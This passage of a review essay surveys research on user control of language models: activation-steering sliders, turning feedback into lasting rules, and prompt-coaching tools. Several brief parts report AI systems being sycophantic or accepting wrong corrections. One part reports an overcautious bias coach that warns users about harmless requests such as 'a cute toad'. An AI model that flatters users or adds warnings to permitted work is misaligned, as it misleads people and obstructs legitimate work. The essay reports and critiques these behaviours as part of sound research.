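However, the "correct" ratings were averages of the same activation scores that the changing chart displayed. The researchers argue that participants still had to combine the readings from a whole conversation, but someone who remembered the chart had an obvious advantage. One participant ignored the chart and, from the replies, found the chatbot "very kind and empathetic". Its empathy score had been negative throughout, so the study counted this as a large error. But if other readers also found the replies kind, that would be a reason to doubt the score instead. The researchers had checked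 the scores against the trait levels requested in their test instructions, but that doesn't show how the replies in this conversation came across to readers.

### Seeing traits without being able to change them

The same team had earlier tested a fixed chart as an aid to designing chatbots. For *Neural Transparency* (2025), 80 people wrote instructions for an emotional-support chatbot, and about half saw a chart of the chatbot's predicted traits before they started chatting. Those who saw it could respond only by rewriting the instructions.

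Participants who saw the chart rated its helpfulness at 5.98 out of 7. But they tried about as many versions of their instructions as people without it (1.64 on average, compared with 1.58), and their final chatbots had similar traits to the other group's. They also felt no better able to predict unintended behaviour. One participant wrote that changing the prompt had altered the character more than expected and that small tweaks were hard. A slider might solve this kind of problem.

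People who saw the chart ended up trusting their chatbot more (5.60 out of 7, compared with 5.13), but the growth in trust over the session did not differ reliably between the groups, so this is weak evidence that the chart caused the difference. If it did, that is worrying because the chart was least reliable for hallucination, the tendency to make things up, which matters a great deal for trust. In the researchers' own tests, the requested trait level explained only 34% of the variation in hallucination scores, compared with 73% to 90% for traits such as empathy and formality.

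### DimSteer: sliders from the model's own drafts

TalkTuner's four attributes would not help much with an e-mail that sounds too eager, and the writer may not know which control they need. Mallavarapu and Gu (2026), in *DimSteer*, get the controls from differences between the model's own drafts:

1. The user enters a request, and the model, Qwen3.5-4B, writes 30 drafts.
2. The system records the activations at one layer and averages them over each draft, so that every draft becomes a single point.
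3. Principal component analysis finds the direction along which the 30 points vary most. It then finds the direction with the most remaining variation at right angles to that one, and repeats this once more.
4. A second language model compares drafts from the two ends of each direction and names the difference in one or two words. It also decides which end has more of the named quality, so that moving a slider to the right always means "more".
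5. The system drops sliders with nearly identical names and shows the rest, with sample text for both ends.
6. When the user moves a slider, the system steers the model along that direction and produces a new draft. A comparison view can highlight the changes.

The sliders were Formality, Enthusiasm and Tone for an announcement about a successful project launch, and Vividness, Sensory and Dissonance for a description of a thunderstorm. If the control users want is missing, they can type in a quality. The system then generates text with and without that quality and uses the difference between the average activations for the two sets of text as the new direction.

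Sixteen people, all regular users of AI writing tools, revised five texts with the sliders and the same five by prompting the same model. The ratings in the table are medians on a seven-point scale.

| | Prompting | DimSteer |
|---|---|---|
| Mental demand | 5 | 2 |
| Effort | 6 | 2 |
| Frustration | 5 | 2 |
| Perceived success | 6 | 6 |
| "I could get the text to match what I had in mind" | 5 | 6 |
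| Average minutes per task | 5.7 | 3.2 |
| Median number of changes per task | 3.5 | 4.5 |

DimSteer took much less effort than prompting. All 16 participants found it less mentally demanding and finished faster with it, even though a slider change took about 15 seconds to produce a new draft. They made slightly more changes than with prompts, so each change must have taken them less time. The difference in how well the text matched what they had in mind was not statistically significant.

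All 16 participants also agreed that the sliders covered things they wanted to adjust, and 15 said they would not have thought to ask for the same changes in a prompt. One wanted the storm to feel more uncomfortable, couldn't find the words, and recognised the idea in the Dissonance slider. This is promising for the gulf of envisioning, because the sliders help people who don't yet have a definite intention. But people may also want a change because an interface offers it. Mallavarapu and Gu asked participants to write down their intended changes before seeing the sliders, which could help separate changes they already wanted from those the sliders suggested. They report telling examples, but not how often the sliders matched the original intentions.

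### Less effort, but not clearly more control

Nine participants felt more in control with DimSteer, and seven with prompting. They split eight to eight on which interface they would rather use for their own writing, although 14 had said DimSteer took less effort. Those who preferred prompting valued its freedom, and one wrote, "It is up to me what I want to change."

The study's rules may have made this split more even. DimSteer also accepts written instructions, but the researchers wanted to test the sliders separately, so they told participants to rely on them. Several participants asked for both sliders and written instructions.

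It is also unclear whether people gained effective control, because no independent judge checked the finished texts against what participants had wanted, and there was no sham slider for comparison.

The comparison with prompting also can't show which part of DimSteer helped. The advantage could come from the way it finds directions, from the suggested labels or simply from having sliders. Mallavarapu and Gu tested the labels separately by asking eight other people to compare them with labels that a commercial chatbot, GPT-5.6 Luna, had suggested from the prompt text. People preferred DimSteer's set in 21 of 32 comparisons. They judged labels from the two sources useful about equally often (81% and 84%), but DimSteer's labels were more often both useful and unexpected (29% and 17%). These participants saw only the words and could not move any sliders, so the result provides little evidence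 about how well the labels help people control the text.

### Sliders compared with prompts

Bo, Passarella-Ward and colleagues (2025), in *Steerable Chatbots*, came closer to measuring effective control, because they recorded what people wanted before the chat. Fourteen participants rated their preferences, such as budget or luxury, and then asked for gift ideas, restaurants, trips and recipes. They tried four chatbots:

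- one had a slider for the preference;
- one set the steering strength beforehand by asking people to choose between pairs of answers;
- one adjusted the strength automatically from people's comments;
- one had no steering and relied on prompts.

The researchers estimated the preference expressed in each answer by comparing its wording with restaurant and shop reviews. These estimates correlated with people's stated preferences at 0.46 with the slider, 0.59 with the paired choices, 0.26 with automatic adjustment and 0.11 with prompts alone. Yet people's ratings of control did not differ significantly between the chatbots. If the match really was better, people gained influence without clearly feeling more in control, which is the reverse of a placebo control.

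The steering strength set by the paired choices, though, had almost no correlation with the preferences in the answers (0.04). One participant's choices had set the chatbot close to the "budget" end by mistake, so they had to keep asking for designer options. People's prompts therefore probably explain part of the good match. Bo and colleagues also describe their prompt-only chatbot as a relatively weak baseline because it didn't help people describe their preferences.

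Sliders are convenient for matters of degree and for preferences that apply to many requests. Five TalkTuner participants volunteered that they preferred its controls to writing long prompts about themselves. Prompts are better for facts, structure and anything that has no slider. Users can also combine the two. Someone with a tight budget who types "I want to treat myself" should get a somewhat more expensive suggestion rather than the most expensive restaurant in town.

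But steering can make a model less responsive to prompts. When Bo and colleagues added a sentence about cost preferences to steered requests, the answers changed significantly for only one of five models. They chose that model for the user study because it still responded to what people typed.

A slider can change the prompt instead of the model's activations. In *From Fixed to Flexible* (2026), 60 people adjusted a chatbot's personality on eight dimensions, and the system inserted the slider values into the prompt with every message. Both kinds of slider can look the same to a user. Comparing them in identical interfaces would show whether activation steering gives people more control. The studies of TalkTuner, DimSteer and Steerable Chatbots did not include this comparison.

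### Why a slider may do the wrong thing

Principal component analysis finds the largest differences between drafts, and each may involve more than one idea. One direction may combine warmth with length, so its label would describe only part of what the slider does. In an earlier test of DimSteer's method, people judged that the texts at the two ends of a direction matched its label in about 76% of ratings. Some labels are also so vague that users can't easily predict the slider's effect, such as what "more Tone" will do to an announcement.

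DimSteer's participants rated the labels as fairly accurate, with a median of 5 out of 7. But their median agreement that the sliders changed only what their labels described was 4.5, which was not reliably above the neutral midpoint of 4. Thirteen of the 16 used the comparison view to check what had changed.

*SteeringSafety* (2025) tested side effects more systematically and found that steering a model to refuse fewer requests also worsened its social behaviour, including sycophancy. The side effects depended on the combination of model, steering method and target behaviour, so a designer who switches to another model has to test every slider again. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) aims to predict, before any steering, which other behaviours will increase or decrease. An interface could show this forecast next to the slider.

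Steering a model too strongly damages its text. In *The Effectiveness of Style Vectors for Steering Large Language Models* (2026), 190 people gave more than 7,000 ratings of texts that researchers had steered towards six emotions. They noticed the stronger emotion in five of the six cases, but beyond a certain strength the texts became harder to understand. Limiting the slider to a fixed safe range may not solve this, because *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) suggests that the strength needed may vary from one request to the next. If so, the same slider position could do nothing to one e-mail and garble another.

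Steering that is too crude for fine adjustments can still be useful for testing an explanation. Labarta, Dreyer and colleagues (2026), in *From Attribution to Action*, gave eight machine-learning practitioners a tool for investigating why an image classifier made mistakes. The tool listed the internal components that contributed most to a result. In one case, the classifier's answer shifted from "doctor" to "nurse" when the person in the picture was a woman. Participants could turn down the component for "woman" and see whether the answer changed.

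All eight participants used steering to test their ideas, and six based their trust mainly on how the model responded, not on how plausible the explanation sounded. All eight also corrected the mistakes, but some did so without working out the cause, so a successful correction doesn't prove that a user has understood the problem. Participants worried about side effects and about whether a correction for one image would work for others.

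### Privacy and access to the model

Seven TalkTuner participants were concerned about privacy, and some feared that companies would use the model's guesses about them for targeted advertising. The model makes these guesses whether or not a dashboard shows them, and one participant valued the dashboard for revealing them. Chen and colleagues argue that steering protects privacy better than prompting, because users don't have to type personal details into a chat that the company may store. But a saved record that a user chose "low socioeconomic status" is also sensitive, and easier to search than a conversation, so the privacy benefit depends on what happens to the settings.

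The categories also limit what users can correct. Chen and colleagues removed a non-binary option because the conversations they generated confused gender identity with sexual orientation. They note that the separate male and female readings can still both be low or both be high, but non-binary users still won't find a label for themselves.

All these interfaces need access to the model's activations, which companies don't give outsiders for closed commercial models. A company could build such controls into its own chatbot. Outside designers can imitate the sliders by writing values into the prompt, but they would have to rely on the model's self-explanations instead of readings of its activations. The chatbots people tried in these studies ran on open models with 3 to 13 billion parameters, and the results may not hold for much larger models.

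## Users coaching the model with feedback and rules

A slider changes only the current draft, so someone who writes to the same senior colleague every week would have to move it each time. They would probably rather teach the system once. Coaching the model is harder than adjusting one draft because the system has to infer from a single complaint what the user would want in other cases.

### From a complaint to a lasting change

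Researchers call the general approach interactive machine teaching. For the eager e-mail, it is a loop of four steps:

1. The user notices a fault, such as the opening "I'd be absolutely thrilled!"
2. The user says what is wrong, perhaps by deleting the line or typing "too gushing".
3. The system turns this into a lasting change, such as the rule "Accept offers plainly in work e-mail."
4. The user checks the change on this draft and on other e-mails.

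Most people habitually take only the first two steps. In *Mutable Transcripts* (2026), 94% of participants said they usually correct a chatbot by sending a follow-up message, and 71% copy an earlier prompt, change it and send it again. Neither habit by itself affects the next conversation.

### What each form of feedback leaves open

| Form | Example for the eager e-mail | What the system still has to guess |
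|---|---|---|
| Rating | A thumbs-down | What was wrong |
| Edit | Rewriting the opening line | Why, and where else the change applies |
| Demonstration | Supplying three earlier e-mails in the right tone | Which features of the examples matter |
| Written rule | "No exclamation marks in work e-mail" | What to do in cases the user didn't foresee |
| Correction to an explanation | Removing "excited" from the listed causes of the tone | How to make its behaviour match the corrected explanation |

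Ratings take the least effort but don't include the reason for a reaction. *Pilot* (Goyal, Choi and Chandrasekharan, 2026) let people shape their own feeds on the social network Bluesky. One participant marked posts down because they couldn't read the language, and the system inferred that they disliked art and design. The system guessed the reason for a reaction wrong at least once for seven of the ten people in the main study.

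When people can reply to a system in words, they use their replies to correct it. *SEAM* (2026) describes a community's shared memory system. Twenty-one people wrote 155 follow-ups to the system's posts, and about a quarter of these corrected the memory or added to it, for example by pointing out that a pet recorded as a cat was really a rat. People left only 27 ratings, 23 of them positive, so a developer who looked only at the ratings would have found little to fix.

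Editing an output by hand lets users make precise changes and keep the parts that already work. In *OmniScribble* (2026), a study of a tool for animated sketches, participants fixed small errors by hand because regenerating a sketch could destroy its good parts. They also accepted imperfect sketches when a better one wasn't worth the wait, so a system that learns from users' behaviour shouldn't treat every unedited output as a success.

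A demonstration shows how to do something but often not why. In *Interactive Program Generation for Modeling Collaborative Physical Activities from Narrated Demonstrations* (2025), Kim, He and colleagues had 20 non-programmers teach football tactics to a system in mixed reality. To show how to lure a defender away from a teammate, people acted out the path to take while explaining its purpose. The system then performed what it had learned so that people could correct it in the same way.

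### Where the correction goes

The same sentence can have very different effects depending on where the system puts it.

| Place | How long the correction lasts | Can the user inspect it? |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation | Until the chat ends or the system drops old messages | Yes, by scrolling back |
| Saved memory | Across chats or projects | If the interface shows it |
| Standing prompt | Until somebody edits the prompt | If the user has access to it |
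| Separate software | Until somebody changes the rule or setting | If the interface shows it |
| Model weights | Until the developer changes the model again | No, not as a separate item |

When a user corrects a summary in the academic search tool from *Generative AI Steering and Human Authoring* (2026), the tool saves the new wording in memory for that workspace. Each time it regenerates the summary, it adds the correction to the prompt with an instruction to use the new wording verbatim.

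Changing a model's weights requires retraining, which is slow and expensive. Lee and Kahng (2026), in *Data-Prompt Co-Evolution*, interviewed five people who build applications with language models, and most preferred to fix problems in the prompt. But a prompt or a saved memory only adds text to the model's input, and the model can still fail to follow it. Separate software can enforce a rule every time, if someone can write the rule in a form the software can process.

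### Correcting the explanation

The idea that people could teach a system by correcting its reasons comes from work on simple classifiers. In *Principles of Explanatory Debugging to Personalize Interactive Machine Learning*, Kulesza, Burnett and colleagues (2015) tested a prototype that sorted messages by topic. It showed which words led to each decision and how much each word counted. Users could add or remove words and change their importance. People who used the prototype understood it 52% better than people who used a conventional learning system understood theirs, and they corrected its mistakes up to twice as quickly.

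In that prototype, users controlled the classifier by editing its explanation. The classifier calculated its answer from the displayed words, so changing a word's importance necessarily changed the calculation. A language model's self-explanation has no such guaranteed link to the output, so a user who corrects it may be correcting an account that doesn't describe how the model produced the output.

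In *No Explainability without Accountability*, Smith-Renner, Fan and colleagues (2020) studied what happens when people see explanations but cannot respond to them. In an experiment with a weaker classifier, explanations frustrated people who had no way to give feedback. Another experiment, with a better classifier, suggested that designers should not ask for detailed feedback without showing an explanation. People also expected the model to improve whether or not they had given it feedback.

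The first result supports Adenuga and Dodge's argument that an explanation needs to come with a control that lets users act on it. The last result matters for chatbots because users may assume that a complaint has taught the system something when it has only changed the current reply. An interface could prevent this by showing whether the system has saved the correction, and where.

### What correcting does to people's opinion of the system

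Dietvorst and colleagues found that people were happier with a forecasting model they could adjust, but correcting a model's errors may have the opposite effect. Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2026), in *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust*, ran three experiments with systems that never learned from participants' feedback, so real improvement could not influence participants' opinions.

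In the first experiment, 107 people reviewed three rounds of 30 photographs in which a simulated system had supposedly marked human faces with boxes. The system was right 80% of the time in every round. Some participants only said whether each result was correct, while others also deleted wrong boxes and drew missing ones. Those who corrected the boxes judged the system's change over time more negatively, although the difference only just reached statistical significance. Their trust in the system and their estimates of its accuracy were not significantly lower, yet the abstract mentions lowered trust and lowered perceived accuracy. The team had reported both effects in a 2020 study, which also supplied part of the data for this experiment.

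The researchers told some participants that the system would learn from their answers, and added a 45-second pause between rounds for the supposed update. In fact, the feedback had no effect. These participants still rated the statement "The system correctly uses my feedback" 4.71 out of 7 on average, so for many of them the feedback worked as a placebo control.

The second and third experiments, with 144 and 94 people, used a simple classifier that sorted textbook passages into history and computer science and listed the five words that had counted most. One group gave no feedback, another corrected the classification and rated the words, and a third also chose better words. The groups did not differ significantly in how accurate they thought the classifier was, how relevant they found the words or how much trust they had. People in all groups thought the classifier became more accurate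 over time, although its accuracy stayed at 80%. In the photograph experiment, people had thought the system became less accurate.

Honeycutt and colleagues suggest that drawing a box around a missed face makes an obvious error memorable, whereas choosing relevant words is a matter of opinion and feels more like shaping the system. This is plausible, but the experiments also differed in the task and in whether people saw an explanation, so they don't isolate the effect of subjectivity. Participants also never saw their corrections have any effect, unlike users of a generative model such as a chatbot, which rewrites the draft as soon as they complain.

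### Turning critiques into rules

*ConstitutionMaker* (Petridis, Donsbach and colleagues, 2023) presents a tool that lets chatbot designers shape a chatbot by giving feedback on its replies. The chatbot offers three possible replies at each turn, because people in an earlier study struggled to imagine a better reply when the one they saw was passable. The designer can praise, criticise or rewrite any of the three. A language model then turns the feedback into a written rule and adds it to the chatbot's prompt.

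One participant told a travel chatbot about a week-long trip to Japan and immediately got a seven-day itinerary. The participant complained that the itinerary ignored the traveller's interests. The tool turned this complaint into a rule that the chatbot should ask about interests before providing an itinerary. The rule is more useful than the complaint because it specifies what the chatbot should do and when.

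Fourteen employees of a large technology company tried this tool and a simpler one that showed a single reply and left them to write the rules themselves. They rated how well their rules guided the chatbot at 5.8 out of 7 with the full tool and 4.0 with the simpler one. With the full tool, they also wrote more rules and found the task less mentally demanding. Petridis and colleagues did not score the chatbots' replies, so the study does not show whether the full tool made the chatbots behave better.

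Praise led to 40 of the 95 rules, and in 37 of those cases participants picked a reason that the tool had suggested. When they criticised a reply, they wrote their own reason in 20 of 28 cases. A rule based on a suggested reason for praise may therefore record a preference that the user would never have thought to state.

Participants' rules went wrong in three ways:

- Some were too vague. "Be cognizant of the user's dietary preferences" had little effect, because its author really wanted the chatbot to ask about preferences and allergies before planning meals.
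- Some were too narrow. One participant praised the chatbot for asking about the budget, and the resulting rule made it ask about nothing else.
- Some contradicted each other. One participant asked for at least ten recommendations and later for only one, and the chatbot alternated between the two.

Petridis and colleagues propose having a language model compare the rules in pairs to find conflicts. The number of pairs grows quickly, from 10 for five rules to 190 for twenty. Many conflicts also arise only in certain situations. For example, a chatbot can follow both "Be brief" and "give a reason for every refusal" until it has to refuse five things at once. Running the chatbot on examples can reveal conflicts that are easy to miss when reading the rules.

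### Growing a test set along with the prompt

Lee and Kahng built a tool for this kind of testing. It generates borderline cases and shows how the model handles them. When the user marks a result as wrong and gives a reason, the tool produces three similar cases to test whether the reason applies more generally. It then proposes a change to the prompt, reruns every saved case and shows the old and new results side by side.

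Sixteen students used the tool and a plain prompt editor to write instructions for moderating online comments. They then labelled 20 real comments as acceptable or problematic, and the researchers compared these labels with the model's decisions under each student's instructions. Agreement, measured by an F1 score that runs from 0 to 1 and falls with both missed problematic comments and false alarms, averaged 0.69 with the tool and 0.56 with the plain editor.

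Few studies of coaching measure effective control this directly. The students' general sense of control was similar with both tools, at 5.9 and 5.3 out of 7. But when asked more specifically whether the AI reflected their adjustments, 13 of the 16 agreed or strongly agreed with the new tool, compared with six with the editor.

The students labelled the comments after writing their instructions, so the examples they had seen may have changed their opinions as well as their prompts. The plain editor also lacked several features, so it is impossible to tell how much the retesting contributed. In a separate simulation with artificial users, one round of revision raised accuracy from 40% to 50% with the full method, but only to 43% without the reasons and similar cases. After eight rounds, accuracy had levelled off at about 59%, even though these artificial users never changed their minds.

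### Why old cases need retesting

Suppose a user has saved 20 requests for work e-mails. The system's drafts are too eager for eight of them and fine for the other 12. The user adds the rule "Never express excitement in work e-mail" and runs all 20 again. The rule fixes six of the eight bad drafts but breaks two of the 12 good ones, because notes congratulating colleagues now sound cold.

Passing before the rule: 12 of 20 = 60%

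Passing after the rule: 12 − 2 + 6 = 16 of 20 = 80%

If the user had retested only the eight failures, they would have seen six improvements and no harm. The full test also showed two new failures, both involving congratulations, so the user can add an exception for those and run the 20 requests again.

Even the full test can make the rule look better than it is, because people tend to save failures. In Lee and Kahng's study, students marked 52% of the cases in their test sets as wrong at some point. Suppose that 95% of the user's everyday e-mails were already fine, and that the rule fixes and breaks the same proportions as in the test:

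0.95 × 10/12 + 0.05 × 6/8 ≈ 0.83

The share of good e-mails would fall from 95% to 83%. At these rates, the rule helps only if more than about 18% of e-mails were bad without it. A test set for deciding whether to keep a rule therefore needs plenty of ordinary cases, or a calculation like this one to correct for having too few.

Results can also change by chance, as with the enthusiasm slider, so running each case several times with and without the rule is a fairer test.

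Checking every draft by hand soon becomes tedious, so Lee and Kahng's tool has a language model judge the new results, using the person's earlier labels as examples. The person can overrule the model's verdicts. This option is useful because language-model judges in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) failed to prefer valid responses to corrupted ones. People should at least check the cases where the verdict changed.

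### Rules that pile up

Goyal and colleagues studied what happens as people accumulate preferences in Pilot, which records each reaction, filter and request in a single list. Ordinary software ranks the posts by that list. A language model can label posts by topic and propose rules, but it doesn't rank anything, and its rules take effect only if the user accepts them. Ten people tried three versions. The simplest had only reaction buttons, the middle one added filters and a visible list of preferences, and the fullest also showed how each preference changed the feed.

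More controls did not necessarily feel like more work. Four of the ten participants found a simpler version more demanding than a fuller one because they had to guess whether an action would do what they meant. In the fullest version, people could click on one topic within a post instead of judging the whole post, so someone who saw a post about Elon Musk and podcasts could ask for less of one and more of the other.

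People seemed to trust the system more when it showed the effects of their rules as well as the rules themselves. Eight of the ten participants agreed that they trusted the system's interpretation in the simplest version, six in the middle version, which listed the rules but not their effects, and nine in the fullest. These numbers are too small to establish a pattern, but participants also pointed to the missing effects in interviews. One noticed that a filter matched nothing and said they would otherwise have kept adding filters.

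Goyal and colleagues use the term "preference debt" for the repair work that quick reactions create. Each reaction is easy to give, but together they can produce a feed that nobody asked for. One participant expected to spoil the feed with casual reactions and then return every couple of days to repair it. Another saw a post again after marking it "rarely show", and would have given up after about two more failures like that. Honeycutt and colleagues cite earlier work that similarly found people were more frustrated when their feedback seemed to have no effect than when they couldn't give any.

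Chatbots that save memories could accumulate the same maintenance problems. A list of saved preferences would be easier to maintain if users could see when each one last affected an answer and pause individual ones to see what changes.

### Corrections that the system has to obey

Chopra, Shankar and colleagues (2026), in *Who's Keeping Score?*, deal with models that ignore instructions by taking the final decision away from the model. Their system, Attune, scores large sets of texts, such as essays or descriptions of injured patients. It works as follows:

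1. A language model compares pairs of texts and gives reasons for preferring one.
2. The system collects the reasons into a list of criteria, such as "unresponsive" for patients.
3. An optimisation program assigns the scores that contradict as few of the comparisons as possible.
4. The system describes the resulting scores as rules that the user can read and change.

If a doctor drags a patient from score 1 to score 3, the program fixes that patient's score at 3 and recalculates the other scores around it. With an ordinary prompt, the doctor could only ask for the change, which the model might not make.

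The researchers compared Attune with prompts that an automatic method had improved using the same feedback. The table shows how often scores exactly matched the experts'.

| | Triage of patients | Essays | Product search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt, no feedback | 36% | 12% | 54% |
| Attune, no feedback | 60% | 18% | 56% |
| Prompt with examples | 46% | 31% | 54% |
| Attune with examples | 63% | 43% | 57% |
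| Prompt with rules | 78% | 41% | 56% |
| Attune with rules | 86% | 58% | 62% |

Attune was more accurate in every comparison, and Chopra and colleagues conclude that it uses feedback more effectively. Feedback did help Attune more than the prompt on the essays and product searches, but the triage results don't clearly support this conclusion. Attune started 24 points ahead in triage, and feedback helped the prompt more. Examples added 10 points to the prompt's accuracy and three to Attune's, while rules added 42 points to the prompt's and 26 to Attune's. Part of Attune's advantage therefore comes from comparing texts with each other rather than from how it uses feedback.

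Eight experts in fields such as medicine and law tried Attune and rated their control over the scoring decisions at 4.0 out of 5 on average, though they had no other system to compare it with. Several valued seeing a plan of the proposed changes before accepting it. The guarantee is limited because a language model still decides which texts meet a criterion, so a rule about unresponsive patients can miss one. This kind of program also works far better for scores than for prose, because users can't express an instruction like "sound less eager" as a condition on a number.

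### When the model only partly takes up a correction

Most generative systems rely on the model to use the feedback. In *Feedback Friction*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested how well models do this under nearly ideal conditions. A model tried to solve a problem, and whenever it failed, a second model that knew the right answer explained the error without revealing the answer. The first model could try again up to ten times. Claude 3.7 and several Llama models improved quickly over the first two to four rounds and then levelled off. On competition mathematics, even the best models remained 15% to 25% below the accuracy they could have reached by using all the feedback.

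The researchers attributed most of the remaining errors to models failing to use clear feedback, not to poor feedback. But better feedback still helped. Llama 4 Maverick solved about 73% of the competition problems when it got explanations and about 47% when it was only told its answer was wrong.

Newer models do better on some tasks. *Feedback Makes Perfect* (2026) had models translate ordinary sentences into a formal language for specifying how a system should behave over time. With informative feedback, Qwen3.8-Max reached 99.5% accuracy and the much smaller, older Qwen2.5-3B reached 44%. With uninformative feedback, they reached 89.9% and 17.5%, respectively. The strongest models needed about 1.2 attempts for each accepted translation. The two Qwen models differ in both size and age, so comparing them doesn't show how much of the gain came from newer training.

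Other results from 2026 are less encouraging. *ReFormBench* (2026) tested ten models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.6, on correcting the format of a response. On its deliberately difficult cases, the models scored between 34% and 65%, and five scored below 50%. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) let models submit answers repeatedly and see their scores. On the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath, 30% of runs ended because the model kept repeating a similar answer. Models can't tell from a score what to fix, so this result shows how they persist with poor feedback, not how they respond to a clear correction.

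These studies mostly use tasks with a right answer. An e-mail has no answer key to check a revision against, and a user can complain that the tone is wrong without knowing how to fix it. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* found that feedback led to more changes to content and fewer purely stylistic ones. Yet a large model's revisions were better without the feedback than with it, so acting on a user's request doesn't guarantee a better result.

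### Corrections that fade in a long conversation

A correction can also be lost after the model has applied it, because language models can process only a limited amount of text at once. When a conversation becomes too long, ConstitutionMaker deletes the oldest messages, along with any instructions given only in those messages. Rules are not lost this way, because the tool stores them separately and adds them to the prompt for every reply. But Petridis and colleagues warn that a model may stop applying older rules as the list grows.

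A model's earlier answers can also interfere with a correction. *The Cost of Conversation* (2026) gave models clues about a video one at a time, and some clues contradicted a model's earlier answer. Fourteen open models repeated the contradicted answer in 29% to 65% of these cases. Four commercial models, including GPT-5.4 and Grok-4.3, did so in 15% to 29%.

On three of the models, removing or hiding the model's earlier replies worked about as well as having a user who knew the right answer reject each mistake. This suggests that users can fix a conversation that has gone wrong simply by changing the original request or starting over. Only 35% of the participants in *Mutable Transcripts* said they normally edit earlier messages, but after trying an interface with an editable history, 88% said they would use one.

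### When the user is wrong

A model that accepted every correction would also accept the mistaken ones. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) gave models the same wrong answer from three sources: the user's own claim, the user's report of what a software tool had returned, and the tool itself. How readily models adopted the answer varied with the model and the source. When the user challenged an answer the model had already given, models tended to give in on the same questions where they adopted a suggestion made at the start, though the correlation was moderate (0.49).

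A mistaken correction does more harm when the system saves it for later use. If a user of the academic search tool replaces an accurate date with a wrong one, the instruction to use the new wording verbatim will repeat the error in every later summary. Attune would also lock in a wrong score as firmly as a right one. For matters of taste, such as the tone of an e-mail, the system should simply obey, because the user is the authority. For facts, it could point out the disagreement, ask for a source and save the correction only after the user confirms it.

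A test of how readily a model accepts corrections should therefore include mistaken corrections as well as good ones. In a hypothetical example, a model accepts 90% of correct corrections and 60% of mistaken ones. Given 100 corrections from a user who is right 90% of the time, it would fix 81 errors and introduce six. If the user were right only half the time, it would fix 45 and introduce 30. The second user would see the model accept 75 corrections and could easily conclude that they were in control of it.

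## The system coaching users to ask for what they want

Some users can't say what is wrong with a draft, even as loosely as "too gushing", or don't realise what their request left out. A system can coach these users by commenting on the request, offering better wording or asking what they have in mind. But to help people find out what they want, the system also has to suggest things they might want, and those suggestions come from the model or its designers.

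### When the system steps in, and who decides

| Form | Example for the eager e-mail | When it usually appears | Who makes the final choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comment on the prompt | "You haven't said how well you know this colleague" | After the user writes the prompt, before any output | The user, who can revise the prompt or ignore the comment |
| Suggested rewrite | "Write a calm, friendly reply that accepts the offer" | At the same point | The user, who accepts or declines ready-made wording |
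| Reflective question | "Do you actually want to join the project?" | Before a draft or between drafts | The user, in their own words |
| Option buttons | Tone: calm, neutral or warm | Beside the first draft | The user, from choices that the system wrote |
| Automatic rewrite | The system rewords the prompt by itself | It doesn't interrupt | The system |

*Prompt Augmentation* (Nielsen, 2025) lists six design patterns for people who struggle to put their needs into words. The patterns include several of these forms, as well as galleries of styles to pick from.

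Automatic rewriting avoids interrupting users but takes the decision away from them. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's automatic prompt rewriting reduces DALL-E 3's performance, study finds* describes an experiment with 1,891 participants at the University of California, Berkeley. When a language model revised people's prompts, the image generator DALL-E 3 lost nearly 58% of its advantage over its predecessor, DALL-E 2. Both generators are old, but a newer model could have the same problem if it added details the user didn't want.

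An interface can also make people think about a prompt without giving them any advice. Joshi and Vogel found that people felt more ownership of short stories when they wrote longer prompts, though it took a strict word minimum to make them do so. They also showed that making people press and hold the submit button can encourage longer prompts.

### Coaching people on their prompts

In Chen, Lee and colleagues' *Is Your Prompt Detailed Enough?* (2024), 132 people used a chatbot, some with a prompt coach. Over half initially thought their prompts were good enough, but the coach got people to add more detail. It also made them think more about their requests, and people who thought more were more likely to believe they trusted the system the right amount.

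The coach did not significantly improve the experience of using the chatbot. Yet people without a coach said they strongly needed help with prompts. So asking users whether they want a coach is a poor way to find out whether they will like having one. Adding details to a prompt also may not change the output in the way the user wants, so a more detailed prompt doesn't prove that the user has more control.

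*Prompt Coaching for Inclusiveness* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2026) studied 344 people using an image generator. Participants randomly received a coach for inclusive prompts, a coach for detailed prompts or no coach, and then created a picture of any character (Penn State, *Prompt coaching tool raises user awareness of bias in generative AI systems*, 2026).

If someone asked for beautiful girls in a forest, the inclusiveness coach warned that the prompt could reinforce the idea that female beauty is mainly physical, and suggested "enchanting individuals in a forest" instead. The new prompt removes the stereotype but no longer mentions girls, so it is less accurate for a user illustrating a story about two sisters.

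People with the inclusiveness coach reported more awareness of algorithmic bias than people without a coach, and more confidence in their prompting than either of the other groups. The coach also made people think more, and thinking more was linked to greater trust in the system. More trust isn't clearly an improvement, since the coach had just warned them that the generator could be biased.

These results describe people's beliefs rather than the content of their pictures. Participants were also asked how much control they felt they had over the tool, but neither Penn State's account nor the paper's abstract gives a result for that question. Their confidence in their prompting can't stand in for that result, because a user can be sure that a prompt is good and still get a picture that leaves out half of what they asked for.

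### Frustration and false alarms

Both coaches made the image generator more frustrating to use, so the inclusiveness coach's talk of bias can't be the only reason. Part of the frustration may have come from having to deal with advice before seeing any picture. Some participants also resented what felt like "a slap on the wrist", and the inclusiveness coach even warned about a request for "a cute toad".

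Warnings like this can easily outnumber useful ones. Suppose that 10 of 100 prompts would benefit from advice on bias. A coach that catches 80% of these and wrongly flags 20% of the rest gives 8 useful warnings and 18 useless ones. Users may stop reading the warnings when more than two thirds of them are false alarms.

Participants also complained that the system warned them about bias and then produced biased images. Good advice on a prompt is no help if the generator doesn't follow the prompt. If the original prompt and the suggested rewrite produce equally stereotyped images over repeated runs, the system shouldn't show the user the suggestion.

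The researchers propose tailoring the advice more closely to each prompt and letting users turn the coach off. Letting users turn it off would reduce frustration, but those who do may be the people the designers most wanted to reach.

The system in Liu, He and colleagues' *Taming Text-to-Image Synthesis for Novices* (2025) coaches the user over several turns and then writes the image prompt. Nineteen reviewers rated it highly, especially the novices among them. The ratings don't show that the pictures came closer to what people had in mind, but novices plausibly gain most from a system that tells them which choices exist.

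### Asking questions or taking over

Maier, Schneider and Feuerriegel (2025), in *Partnering with Generative AI*, compared several kinds of help in the same creative task. They asked 486 people to think of new uses for car parts such as cameras, sensors and speakers. Participants worked in one of five ways:

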